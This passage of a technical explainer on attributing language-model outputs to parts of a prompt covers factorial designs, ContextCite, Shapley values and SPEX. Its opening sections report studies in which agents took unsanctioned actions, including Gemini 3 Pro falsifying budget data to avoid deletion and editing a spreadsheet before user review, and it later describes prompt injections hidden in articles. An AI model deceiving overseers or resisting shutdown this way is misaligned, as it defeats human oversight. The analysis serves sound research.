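To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted the equation with only the strategic factors, only the non-strategic ones, both, and neither. They measured how much the strategic factors improved the fit on their own and when added to the non-strategic factors. The strategic share was the average of these two improvements divided by the improvement from all 12 factors. It was slightly over half overall, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data.

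UK AISI points out that this near-equal split depends on which factors the researchers chose. The choice of environments also matters. In one, a user asked the assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and the researchers counted not sending it as unsanctioned. The Claude 4.5 models often asked for clarification first, which may be sensible. When the researchers excluded this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller for the more capable half of the models.

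The main equation has no interaction terms. It assumes, for example, that a threat multiplies the odds of an unsanctioned action by the same amount whether or not the AI has a goal. Järviniemi and colleagues briefly tested whether the action's likely success mattered more when the AI had a goal, when there was no oversight, or with certain reasoning instructions, and found no significant interactions. They did not look further, partly because estimates of interactions are more uncertain and many interactions would average out across models and environments.

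That choice is reasonable for ranking average effects, but interactions that average out can still be large in a particular setting. In a check on selected models and environments, even an equation with extra factors specific to each environment explained only about half of the predictable variation. Interactions and features missing from the equation may each account for some of the rest.

### Circular analysis

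Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw no unsanctioned behavior in the first versions of these environments, so they revised the environments to produce some. This risks circular analysis, which here means tuning a prompt until a behavior appears, then removing a factor and treating the drop in that behavior as evidence of the factor's general effect.

Suppose a threat raises the rate of a behavior from 1% to 5% in one version of an environment and lowers it from 5% to 1% in another. On average, the threat has no effect. But an investigator who tunes the environment with the threat always present will choose the first version, because its rate is 5% instead of 1%. Removing the threat will then reduce the rate to 1%, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that threats generally increase the behavior. Repeating the runs won't correct this mistake, because the drop is real in that version.

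Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing each revision with random combinations of the factors and randomly chosen models. If half of the runs include the threat, both versions in the example average 3%, and the investigator has no reason to prefer either.

Their safeguard was only partial because they sampled some levels more often to get more cases of the behavior. For instance, goal conflict was present in 75% of samples. At that frequency, the two versions in the example would average 4% and 2%, so the investigator would still tend to choose the first. The researchers acknowledge this bias but don't think it is large enough to be a major limitation. The results may also not apply to ordinary use, since the researchers still selected environments in which the behavior occurred.

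### Small changes with large effects

In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, Hopman and colleagues examined individual configurations instead of estimating average effects. In four realistic scenarios, they measured how often agents schemed, meaning that they covertly pursued a goal their user would not want. Without added encouragement, rates were near zero. The highest was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro in a scenario where the agent could falsify budget data to avoid being deleted.

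Adding one snippet from the system prompt of a commercial browsing assistant raised that rate to 59%. Hopman and colleagues then made further changes to this configuration:

| Change | Scheming rate |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Remove the file-editing tool | 7% |
| Remove all tools | 63% |
| Threaten replacement instead of deletion | 3% |
| Make the agent's analysis less decisive | 7% |

The tools' effects can't be additive in percentage points. Removing the file-editing tool lowered the rate by 52 points when the other tools were present. If adding it to an agent with no tools raised the rate by the same amount, the rate would be 63 + 52 = 115%, which is impossible. In log-odds, the same assumption predicts a rate of about 97%, so the three results don't prove an interaction on that scale. Testing an agent with only the file-editing tool would show whether there is one.

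The last two changes in the table lowered the rate by 56 and 52 points, a total of 108, although the starting rate was only 59%. A high rate of scheming seems to have required both a threat of deletion and an analysis that could affect the decision. In the refund example, by contrast, the separate drops added up to much less than the effect of removing everything, because the assistant had other reasons to offer refunds.

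Telling the agent that the user would review its spreadsheet later sometimes increased scheming, by as much as 25%. The agent's written reasoning suggested that mentioning the review drew the agent's attention to the chance to edit the spreadsheet beforehand. An average over many settings can hide such an increase. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, oversight had a large effect less often than goals did, and the direction of its effect was less consistent.

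Hopman and colleagues chose the snippet and the model because together they produced a high rate of the behavior, so their analysis may be circular. Most changes to a configuration chosen this way are likely to reduce the behavior, whatever their typical effect elsewhere. The results are good evidence that this configuration is fragile, but weaker evidence about how deletion threats affect agents in general. The UK study's random combinations are more informative about that general effect.

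### Format, persona and urgency

In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) used a full factorial design to test three kinds of instruction that programmers often combine. A prompt could require JSON, XML or no particular format; assign the model an expert persona, a generic developer persona or none; and include an extreme emergency, a moderate appeal for care or no urgent language. They tested all 27 combinations on five OpenAI models with 164 programming problems.

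They defined the interaction as the actual success rate minus the rate predicted by adding the separate effects to the baseline:

interaction = actual rate − (baseline + format effect + persona effect + urgency effect)

GPT-4o-mini fell short of the prediction in all eight combinations of three constraints, by an average of 7.6 percentage points. GPT-4o fell short by 4.2 points on average, while the two GPT-4.1 models slightly exceeded their predictions. Jadhav and colleagues call the result a three-way interaction, but it differs from Yates's definition by more than the halving. They measured each effect with the other two constraints absent, so the shortfall combines three two-way interactions with the three-way one. In the refund example, their formula gives 95 − (2 + 2 + 4 + 88) = −1 point, although the three-way interaction is −78. The large interactions almost cancel out:

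80 (A and B) − 1 (A and C) − 2 (B and C) − 78 (all three) = −1

The published averages for GPT-4o-mini are detailed enough to separate these parts. Even without a persona, prompts that combined a required format with urgent language had an average success rate of 79%, 10 points below the predicted 89%. The three-way interaction, averaged over the eight combinations, is about zero. The shortfall therefore comes mainly from format and urgency, and the persona contributes little.

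Jadhav and colleagues describe the result as degradation, which is also misleading. Each required format and each urgent message improved GPT-4o-mini's score when used alone, but the gains were not additive when the two were combined. Only two of the eight combinations scored below the prompt with no constraints, each by one problem.

The eight shortfalls are not independent either. The formula subtracts three separate scores from the actual one and adds the baseline twice, so if the baseline came out 3 points too low by chance, all eight results would be 6 points too low. GPT-4o may also have reached a ceiling, because the additive prediction for two of its combinations was 94.5%, higher than any score from the five models.

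The paper's strongest significance test for GPT-4o-mini compares the best one-constraint prompt (82.9%) with the worst three-constraint prompt (73.2%; p = 0.004). But choosing these two prompts after seeing the results exaggerates the difference, and comparing two prompts does not test for an interaction. Jadhav and colleagues' advice to test the complete prompt is still sound, because the constraints' separate effects predicted the complete prompt's performance poorly for GPT-4o-mini, whichever constraints were responsible.

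## Attributing an output across a long prompt

Testing every combination is practical for three factors but not for a long prompt. A text of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹ versions with different sentences removed. Investigators instead run a small sample of the versions and fit a surrogate model, a simple function that predicts the outcome from which parts of the prompt are present. They use it to estimate the effect of each part. These estimates are useful only if the surrogate model also predicts the outcome for versions outside the sample.

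### ContextCite

In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica using a text of 98 sentences. Their method, ContextCite, attributes such an answer in six steps:

1. Divide the text into parts, in this case sentences.
2. Make 32 shortened versions of the text, keeping or removing each sentence at random with equal probability.
3. For each version, compute the probability that the model gives to its original response.
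4. Convert each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
5. Fit a sparse linear regression that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present.
6. Use the regression weights as the sentences' scores.

Step 4 is needed because a linear regression can predict values below 0 or above 1, which probabilities can't take. Log-odds have no such limits. Any particular long response has a tiny probability, so its log-odds nearly equal its log-probability.

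The surrogate model in step 5 is:

predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₉₈v₉₈

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and wᵢ is the sentence's weight. With 98 weights and only 32 data points, an ordinary regression has infinitely many perfect solutions. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a regression that minimizes:

average squared error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₉₈|)

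The second term penalizes every weight that isn't zero, so most weights end up at exactly zero. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty makes sense if the response depends on only a few sentences. In the Antarctica example, it depended mainly on two. The log-odds fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were present, and removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of the changes from removing each alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also removed single sentences from news articles and Wikipedia pages, and counted the sentences whose removal changed the probability of a generated statement by at least a factor of two. They often found few such sentences, even in long texts.

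If k of a prompt's d parts affect the output, the number of prompt versions needed grows in proportion to k × log(d). A much longer prompt therefore takes only a few more runs, provided the output still depends on the same number of parts.

Each weight is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio. When Llama 3 70B named Steven Wilson as an artist who had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, the highest weight for any sentence in the prompt was 7.96. According to the surrogate model, including that sentence multiplied the odds of the response by about 2,900.

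According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, running 32 versions takes 32 times as much compute as generating the response, although the runs can take place in parallel. The method can reuse these runs to attribute any single statement in the response, using the statement's probability given the part of the response before it. Conditioning on the earlier text can hide indirect causes. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, so removing the birth date from the prompt may hardly change the probability of the second. *Tokengeist* (2026) deals with such chains in conversations with AI agents by applying attribution recursively, and each call to ContextCite uses 64 forward passes.

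### What a random-removal score measures

When each of 98 sentences has a 50% chance of being kept, nearly all versions contain between 39 and 59 sentences. ContextCite's scores, like AT2's, therefore measure effects when about half of the text is missing, so they can differ from leave-one-out effects.

This makes random removal much better at finding parts that have substitutes. In the refund example, the policy line has a leave-one-out effect of 7 points but an average effect of 67 points under random removal.

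Random removal also saves runs when the outcome is an action instead of a probability. Leave-one-out needs 15,785 runs for the 40-line prompt, while random removal can estimate all 40 main effects with the same power in about 770 runs. Neither figure includes a correction for testing 40 lines.

### Measuring the quality of the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures of quality. The first is the drop in log-probability after removing the k parts with the highest scores:

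top-k drop = log p(response | full text) − log p(response | text without the top k parts)

A larger drop means the method found more influential parts. No method can beat exact leave-one-out when k is 1, because it finds the single part whose removal has the largest effect.

The other measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests how well the scores predict the effect of new random removals from the prompt. For each new version of the prompt, the investigator adds up the scores of the parts that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response. It is 1 if the sums put all the versions in the right order and about 0 if they do no better than chance.

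With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on both measures. The tests covered two models and three datasets, two made up of questions and one of news summaries. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* later tested ContextCite and three other methods on three open models. ContextCite had the highest LDS in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with scores between 0.77 and 0.97.

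The ranking by top-k drop was less consistent. On HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B, removing ContextCite's top five parts lowered the log-probability by 86.8, compared with 31.8 for AttriBoT, the fast approximation of leave-one-out. With Qwen 3 8B, the order reversed, with drops of 92.2 for ContextCite and 126.4 for AttriBoT.

Both measures favor methods that resemble them. ContextCite fits its scores to random removals, and the LDS tests those scores on more random removals. The same paper therefore measured whether the top parts helped the model answer correctly. It gave Qwen 3 32B cybersecurity questions with six passages each. ContextCite's top three passages alone provided 78% of the accuracy gain from all six, but removing those three lost only 19% of the gain. The other passages apparently contained much of the same information. For TracLLM, a method that searches long texts for influential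 passages, the figures were 100% and 44%, although its LDS was lower than ContextCite's in every test.

A surrogate model can also have a high LDS and still miss an interaction. Fitting ContextCite's regression to all eight refund rates, without the LASSO penalty, gives scores of 1.5 for the instruction to please customers (A), 1.8 for the defect report (B) and 4.4 for the policy line (C). This surrogate predicts a refund rate of 43% for A and B together, but the true rate is 88%. It still ranks the eight prompts in the right order, so its LDS is 1, the highest possible.

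A more practical test is whether a known cause gets a high score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in articles to hijack the model's response, an attack known as prompt injection. ContextCite gave the hidden text the highest score more than 95% of the time, though some test sets had only about 20 cases each.

One of the failures may have been a correct attribution. The attack was hidden text meant to make the model refuse to summarize an article about Tupper Lake, New York, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused to summarize the article even without the hidden text, so that sentence may well have caused the refusal.

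### Shapley values

The Shapley value is another way to give each part one score. It comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. For a prompt, an investigator starts with none of the parts, adds them one at a time and records how much each one changes the outcome. The amounts depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages them over all possible orders. For the refund table, in percentage points:

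| Order of adding | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 4 | 87 |
| B, A, C | 82 | 4 | 7 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 4 | 86 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 4 | 88 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 88 |
| **Shapley value** | **15.5** | **17** | **60.5** |

The general formula gets the same result without listing the orders. For part i of n, where S is any set of the other parts and f is the outcome:

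Shapley value of i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

For A, the four sets are the empty set, B, C, and B with C:

(1/3 × 2) + (1/6 × 82) + (1/6 × 1) + (1/3 × 3) = 15.5

The three Shapley values add up to 93 points, the difference between the refund rate with all three factors (95%) and with none (2%). Leave-one-out effects add up to 14 points and main effects to 112.5. Shapley values are therefore attractive for dividing the whole outcome among the parts.

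Computing exact Shapley values for a prompt with n parts requires running the model on all 2ⁿ combinations of those parts. For long prompts, investigators instead average each part's effect over a sample of the orders in which the parts can be added. For a prompt of 98 sentences, a sample of 100 orders requires running the model on about 9,700 versions of the prompt.

A cheaper approximation, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear surrogate model but gives versions different weights according to how many parts they contain. For a version with s of d parts:

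weight = (d − 1) / [(number of versions with s parts) × s × (d − s)]

With 98 sentences, the versions that contain one sentence together receive about 25 times as much weight as those that contain 49. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite's equal weights identified sentences with larger effects, especially with few removals.

In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) used Shapley values to score the worked examples in a prompt. The prompt showed four movie reviews with their labels, then asked whether another, enthusiastic review was positive or negative. All four examples had negative scores for the answer "Positive", including one that was a positive review. The scores add up to −0.56, so the examples together made the correct answer less likely. But the scores don't show whether each example would have this effect alone or only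 in combination with others.

Shapley values omit the same information in the refund example. A different assistant could have a refund rate that starts at 2% and rises by 15.5 points for A, 17 for B and 60.5 for C, with no interactions. It would have the same Shapley values as the original assistant, but without the policy line, A and B together would produce refunds in 34.5% of its runs, compared with 88% for the original. In the original assistant, A adds 82 points in one of the six orders and no more than 3 in the others, but its score of 15.5 doesn't show that it has little effect without B.

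### Why separate word scores mislead

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, illustrate the problem with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress." Methods that score each word separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although neither word is praise. The following invented numbers show how this can happen. Each is the probability that a model labels the sentence positive when some of its words are hidden:

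| Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Neither "never" nor "fails" | 70% |
| "never" only | 20% |
| "fails" only | 10% |
| Both | 95% |

"Never" lowers the probability by 50 points when "fails" is hidden and raises it by 85 when "fails" is present. Its average effect is 17.5 points, and the same calculation gives 7.5 points for "fails". Both averages are positive, even though adding either word alone makes the sentence sound negative. The important effect is the interaction between the two words, which is 135 points.

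An investigator who suspects that two particular words jointly affect the output can test them directly, but a long prompt has too many combinations to test them all. A prompt with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and about 79 million sets of up to five parts. Methods that estimate a separate term for every possible set become impractical when a prompt has more than about 20 parts.

### How SPEX searches for interactions

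SPEX treats the outcome as a function of which parts are masked, meaning hidden from the model. It writes this function as a Fourier expansion, a sum with one term F(S) for every set S of parts:

outcome = Σ (−1)^(number of parts of S that are present) × F(S)

A term is added if an even number of its parts are present and subtracted if the number is odd. For the refund table, the terms are:

| Set | F(S) |
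|---|---|
| None | 58.5 |
| A | −11 |
| B | −11.75 |
| C | −33.5 |
| A and B | 10.25 |
| A and C | −10 |
| B and C | −10.25 |
| A, B and C | 9.75 |

The first term is the average refund rate over the eight prompts. The term for one factor is half its main effect with the sign reversed, and the term for a pair is a quarter of the pair's average interaction. When A and B are present and C is absent, the expansion gives the correct rate:

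58.5 + 11 + 11.75 − 33.5 + 10.25 + 10 + 10.25 + 9.75 = 88

The expansion also shows how Shapley values lose information about pairs. A part's Shapley value depends only on the terms for sets with an odd number of parts. For A it is −2 × (−11 + 9.75/3) = 15.5, which leaves out the term for A and B.

The expansion for a prompt with 100 parts has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, about 10³⁰. SPEX assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero and that the large ones involve only a few parts each. This can be true even when a few parts interact strongly. If someone added 97 irrelevant lines to the refund prompt, the expansion would still have only eight nonzero terms.

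To find the large terms, SPEX aliases terms, as a fractional factorial design does. It uses 256 related masks to sort all the terms into 256 groups and measure the sum of each group. If few terms are large, most groups contain at most one of them, so a large sum usually comes from a single term. However, the sum doesn't show which set of parts that term belongs to.

To identify the set, SPEX repeats the 256 masks with certain parts switched from present to hidden or from hidden to present. This reverses the sign of a term if its set contains an odd number of the switched parts, so each repetition shows whether that number is odd or even. Suppose the unknown set is "never" and "fails". Switching "never" alone reverses the sign, but switching both words leaves it unchanged.

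Switching one part at a time would identify any set, but 1,000 parts would take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX instead chooses which parts to switch using a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications. Such codes add redundant information to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some of it arrives wrong. Here the message is the list of parts in the set, and the errors come from smaller terms in the same group, which can make a sign appear reversed when it isn't. With the researchers' settings, about 50 repetitions are enough for 1,000 parts. Decoding is guaranteed to succeed if the parts in the set and the wrong signs total at most five, so a pair can be identified despite up to three wrong signs.

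Two large terms can still fall into the same group, so SPEX uses three different groupings. Terms that share a group in one will usually be separate in another. After decoding a term, SPEX subtracts it from the sums and tries again to decode the rest.

### What SPEX found

Kang and colleagues tested how well each surrogate model predicted the language model's output for 10,000 new random masks. They measured this with R², the share of the variation in the output that the predictions explain. An additive surrogate model of the refund rates has an R² of 0.77, while one that includes every interaction has an R² of 1. On long movie reviews and question-answering texts, SPEX predicted outputs up to about 20% better than methods that don't model interactions.

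HotpotQA provides a different check, because people have labeled the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions that each method found and calculated the share of their sentences that were labeled. SPEX had the highest share at every number of masks they tested. In a text of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three labeled sentences. This is encouraging, but the labels identify sentences that support the answer, which are not always the ones that caused the model to give it.

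They also used SPEX to investigate a reasoning error. In an altered version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading away from five people tied to the track. A bystander can pull a lever to change its direction but may strain a muscle doing so. They asked GPT-4o mini whether it is true or false that the bystander should not pull the lever, and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

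According to estimated Shapley values, the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the wrong answer. SPEX also found a four-way interaction between these two occurrences, "pulling" and "lever" that favored the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overlearned the original puzzle, in which the trolley is heading toward the people. The interaction fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. A more direct test would be to replace the trolley and lever with a different vehicle and control, then see whether the model still makes the mistake.

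SPEX's main drawback is the number of model runs it needs, which Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, estimate at about 20,000 for a prompt with 100 parts. With fewer runs, it can do worse than LASSO, a method that ignores interactions between parts. When they limited each method to about 5,000 runs for a prompt of that size, SPEX found more influential parts than LASSO on movie reviews but not on their other three datasets.

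### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that an important set of parts usually has important subsets. To check this, Butler and colleagues took the largest terms that SPEX had found in movie reviews and image captions and removed one part from each set. More than 80% of the time, the smaller set was also among the largest terms.

Decision trees suit this structure because they test for one part at a time. For the refund table, a tree can first check whether the policy line is present. If it is, the tree predicts 92%. If not, the tree checks for the instruction to please customers, and predicts 4% if that is missing too. If the instruction is present, the tree checks for the defect report and predicts 88% with it and 4% without it. This small tree predicts all eight rates to within 3 points.

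ProxySPEX uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It runs the language model on randomly masked prompts, fits the trees to the results, calculates the trees' Fourier terms exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on movie reviews and image captions.

| Method | Approximate model runs for 100 parts | Finds interactions |
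|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 | No |
| ContextCite | 32 or more | No |
| SPEX | 20,000 | Yes |
| ProxySPEX | 2,000 | Yes |

ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs and predicted outputs 15% to 25% better than LASSO on average. It was only about three times as fast as SPEX with a small language model and five times as fast with a larger image-and-text model, because fitting the trees takes longer than SPEX's decoding.

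Even 2,000 runs are a lot to explain one output from a long prompt. ContextCite is a reasonable first step. An interaction search takes more computation, so it makes the most sense when ContextCite's predictions are poor or when you have reason to suspect that parts of the prompt affect the output only in combination.

### ProxySHAP

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, which also fits boosted trees but calculates Shapley values and interactions directly from them. ProxySPEX extracts Fourier terms from the trees, which in the worst case takes time that grows exponentially with their depth. ProxySHAP's calculation takes time proportional to the size of the trees, which makes deeper trees practical.

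The method can also correct for errors in the trees. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of outcomes, so it splits into two parts:

value for the language model = value for the trees + value for the trees' errors

ProxySHAP calculates the first part exactly and estimates the second from the same runs used to fit the trees. The correction usually improves scores for single parts. It can make scores for interactions worse, because the bound on its variance grows in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ / m, where n is the number of parts in the prompt, k is the number in the interaction and m is the number of runs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for prompts with fewer than 30 parts, or when m is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. For three-way interactions among 100 parts, the second condition requires far more than 10,000 runs.

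Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP estimated interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX and an extension of Kernel SHAP, often by orders of magnitude. However, 32 of the datasets are tabular, and the models being explained there were often boosted trees, which favors ProxySHAP because its surrogate model also uses boosted trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other models, including language models. In a test with 60 to 72 image patches and words, using the correction took about ten times as long as using the trees alone and did not improve the results, so trees without the correction are the better choice for long prompts.

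### When many parts matter

All of these methods need some simplifying structure, and duplicate information can break it. Suppose ten retrieved documents state the same fact and the model needs only one of them to answer correctly. If each document has an even chance of being removed, all ten are missing from an average of only one in 1,024 versions of the prompt. A set of 32 random versions has about a 3% chance of including such a version. The other 97% of the time, the answer never changes and all ten documents receive a score of zero.

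A Fourier search does no better. The expansion for these ten documents has 1,023 terms besides the average, each only a tenth of a percentage point in size, so none stands out even though the documents together determine the answer. Removing near-copies before the search helps, as it does for leave-one-out.

Sparsity can also fail when the outcome depends slightly on many parts. The overall tone of a response might reflect dozens of lines, each with little effect alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite's LDS was lower when they scored words instead of sentences. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. In such cases the method may need more removals, and a linear surrogate model may not be accurate enough.

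Another weakness of boosted trees is that they rely on smaller effects to find larger interactions. When Butler and colleagues tested them on an artificial function with ten random five-way interactions and no smaller ones, the trees predicted it poorly, even though the function was sparse.

Liaw and colleagues point out that surrogate models have no formal guarantee of accuracy for modern AI systems. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend leaving some of the random removals out of the fit and using them to check the surrogate's predictions. Poor predictions are a reason to distrust the scores, but good ones are less reassuring because random removals rarely delete every copy of a repeated fact. A relevant part of the prompt can also get a low score if the model had already learned the answer in training.

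### Prompts with half the text missing

Random removal often produces text that no user would write. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the second sentence makes "he" refer to John, which changes the meaning of the third.

Kang and colleagues replaced masked words with a marker for unknown text. The placeholder bias that Sridhar and colleagues found is a particular concern here because half the words were masked.

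Checking predictions on new masks can't detect this problem, because the new prompts are just as unnatural as the ones used to fit the surrogate model. A surrogate model could have an R² close to 1 and still describe only how the language model handles unnatural prompts.

Miglani and colleagues recommend replacing parts of the prompt with plausible alternatives instead of masking them. In a prompt about a lawyer named Dave who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, masking only "Palm" would leave a city that doesn't exist. Replacing "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" gives a natural sentence, but the city and state should change together. The scores then measure the effect of saying that Dave lives in Palm Coast rather than Seattle, and a different replacement could give different scores.

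Investigators need to write plausible alternatives only for the parts that the search identifies, which saves a lot of work when a prompt has hundreds of parts. For example, a search of a customer-service prompt with several hundred lines might single out the instruction to please customers, the defect report and the policy line. The investigator can then measure the effects of these three parts with a full factorial experiment, using eight readable prompts to cover every combination of original and alternative text. The rest of the prompt stays the same.

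## Finding the different combinations that give the same output

In the refund example, the assistant offers refunds when its prompt contains either the policy line (C) or both the instruction to please customers (A) and the defect report (B). With three factors, this is easy to see in a full table of rates. For a longer prompt, an investigator has to search for the combinations that are enough to produce the output and the removals that would stop it.

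### Redundancy, overdetermination and alternative causes

Two parts of a prompt are redundant if they carry the same information, as when two retrieved documents state the same fact. If either document is missing, the model can still get the fact from the other.

An output is overdetermined when the prompt contains two independent causes, each sufficient to produce it. In the full refund prompt, the policy line permits refunds, while the instruction and the defect report together produce them for an unrelated reason.

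Alternative causes of the same output can occur in different prompts. Suppose one customer's prompt contains only the policy line, and another's only the instruction and the defect report. Both customers will probably get refunds, and leave-one-out works well on each prompt. Removing the policy line lowers the first customer's refund rate from 90% to 2%, and removing the defect report lowers the second customer's from 88% to 4%. But neither result applies to the other customer's prompt.

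Removal tests can't distinguish redundancy from overdetermination, because in both cases removing one cause changes little and removing both changes a lot. Editing the content can help. If two documents say that a suitcase costs $40, changing the price in one of them to $50 makes them contradict each other. Changing the defect from a broken zipper to a broken wheel does not contradict the policy line, because the defect and the policy line are about different things.

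### Minimal sufficient sets and minimal removal sets

A minimal sufficient set yields the outcome by itself but stops doing so if any member is removed. With a threshold of 50%, five of the eight refund prompts yield a refund: C alone, A and B, A and C, B and C, and all three. The last three are not minimal because each contains C, which is sufficient alone. The minimal sufficient sets are {C} and {A, B}.

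A minimal removal set is a set of factors whose removal from the full prompt prevents the outcome, although removing only some of them does not. The prompt-counterfactual explanations of Goethals and colleagues are minimal removal sets. In the refund example, the minimal removal sets are the two pairs their algorithm finds, {A, C} and {B, C}.

Either list can be worked out from the other. To stop the refunds, someone has to break every minimal sufficient set by removing at least one of its members. Breaking {C} means removing C, and breaking {A, B} means removing A or B, which gives {A, C} and {B, C}. In the other direction, a prompt that yields a refund must contain at least one member of every minimal removal set. The smallest combinations that overlap both {A, C} and {B, C} are {C} and {A, B}. In logic, these are two ways of writing the same rule:

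(A and B) or C = (A or C) and (B or C)

The number of minimal sufficient sets can differ greatly from the number of minimal removal sets. Suppose an answer requires ten facts and each fact appears in two documents. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sufficient sets, because the model can get each fact from either document. There are only ten minimal removal sets, each made up of the two documents that state a particular fact.

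This relationship holds only if adding a factor never prevents the outcome. In the invented figures for "Her acting never fails to impress", hiding either "never" or "fails" makes the label "positive" unlikely, but hiding both brings its probability back up to 70%. Each word is a removal set by itself, yet the model still answers "positive" when both are hidden. A line such as "Never refund sale items" can cause the same problem in a customer-service prompt, so it's best to look for prohibitions first and keep them fixed during the search.

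### How coarsely to define the output

The sets also depend on what counts as the same output. Suppose the assistant writes "Our policy allows this refund" when it has only the policy line, C, and "We're sorry about the defect, so we're refunding you" when it has only A and B. If the outcome is any refund, there are two minimal sufficient sets, {A, B} and {C}. If the outcome is a refund that cites the policy, there is probably only one, {C}. If the outcome is the exact text, nearly every part of the prompt may matter, because almost any edit can change the wording.

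*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) makes a similar point with a forest fire. Lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. If the outcome is that the forest burned, it would have happened without the lightning. But if the description of the outcome distinguishes a fire with both causes from a fire with only one, removing the lightning changes the outcome. Halpern considers this reasonable, since someone who includes the mechanism in the description presumably cares about it.

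A lopsided description can also favor one cause. In another version of the example, Halpern separates out only the fires that start without lightning. The lightning then counts as a cause of the fire and the match does not, even though either alone would have burned the forest. Similarly, a company that logs only whether a refund message cites the policy could easily conclude that the policy line is the only cause of its refunds.

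The threshold matters for the same reason. In the refund example, any threshold between 6% and 88% gives the same sets, but stricter or looser ones do not:

| Rate that counts as yielding refunds | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal removal sets |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | {B}, {C} | {B, C} |
| At least 50% | {C}, {A, B} | {A, C}, {B, C} |
| At least 90% | {C} | {C} |
| At least 93% | {A, B, C} | {A}, {B}, {C} |

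A company that wants refunds in fewer than 5% of cases has to remove B and C, because removing A and C leaves a rate of 6%. If the threshold is 93%, only the full prompt reaches it, so removing any one factor brings the rate below the threshold.

### A search procedure

The search has four steps:

1. From the full prompt, jointly remove all the parts that might substitute for one another.
2. Start with none of the tested parts and add each one alone. This finds any single part that is sufficient.
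3. Test pairs, then sets of three, skipping any set that contains a smaller sufficient one.
4. Run each set again on fresh samples, both complete and with each member missing.

The third step takes a lot of computation, because testing every set of up to three lines from a 40-line prompt requires 10,700 prompts, or 107,000 runs if each prompt is run ten times.

A greedy search takes far fewer runs. The investigator removes one line from the full prompt, runs it again, and puts the line back only if the outcome changes. After doing this for each remaining line in turn, the investigator has a minimal sufficient set. In the refund example, removing A and then B leaves {C}. Removing C, the policy line, first leaves {A, B}, because the rate is still 88% without C but then falls if either A or B is removed. The order of removal determines which set the search finds, so one search can't show that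 a set is the only one.

The link between the two kinds of sets lets an investigator find the remaining sufficient sets. Suppose the prompt contains the three refund factors and 37 irrelevant lines, and the search has found {C}. The investigator then restores every line except C. The assistant still offers refunds, so the remaining lines must contain another sufficient set, and a second greedy search finds {A, B}. Any further set would have to lack C and at least one of A and B, so it would still produce refunds after removing A and C, or after removing B and C. Each removal stops the refunds, so there are no more sets.

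This takes 83 prompts, each run ten times, for a total of 830 runs. Ten runs per prompt are enough here because the rates are far apart. If a prompt's true rate is 88%, the chance of getting fewer than five refunds in ten runs is less than 1 in 2,000.

Mistakes are more likely when rates are closer to the threshold, and a single mistake can make the rest of the search go wrong. A greedy search can also lower the rate by a few points with each removal, so the final set may barely pass a threshold of 50% even though the full prompt had a rate of 95%. The investigator should therefore report the final set's rate, not only that it passed.

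### JoPA

*JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses optimization to search for words in a prompt whose joint removal makes the original response less likely. Its motivating example is the prompt "Write a story about a doctor and his patient." Removing either "doctor" or "patient" changes the story little, because the model can infer one from the other. Removing one word at a time would therefore make "his" look like the most important word.

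The investigator chooses k, the number of tokens to hide. JoPA then looks for the k tokens that maximize:

p(response | full prompt) − p(response | prompt with the k tokens hidden)

An earlier version of the paper, *XPROMPT* (2024), gives the algorithm:

1. Calculate how sensitive this difference is to each token, using one gradient calculation on the full prompt.
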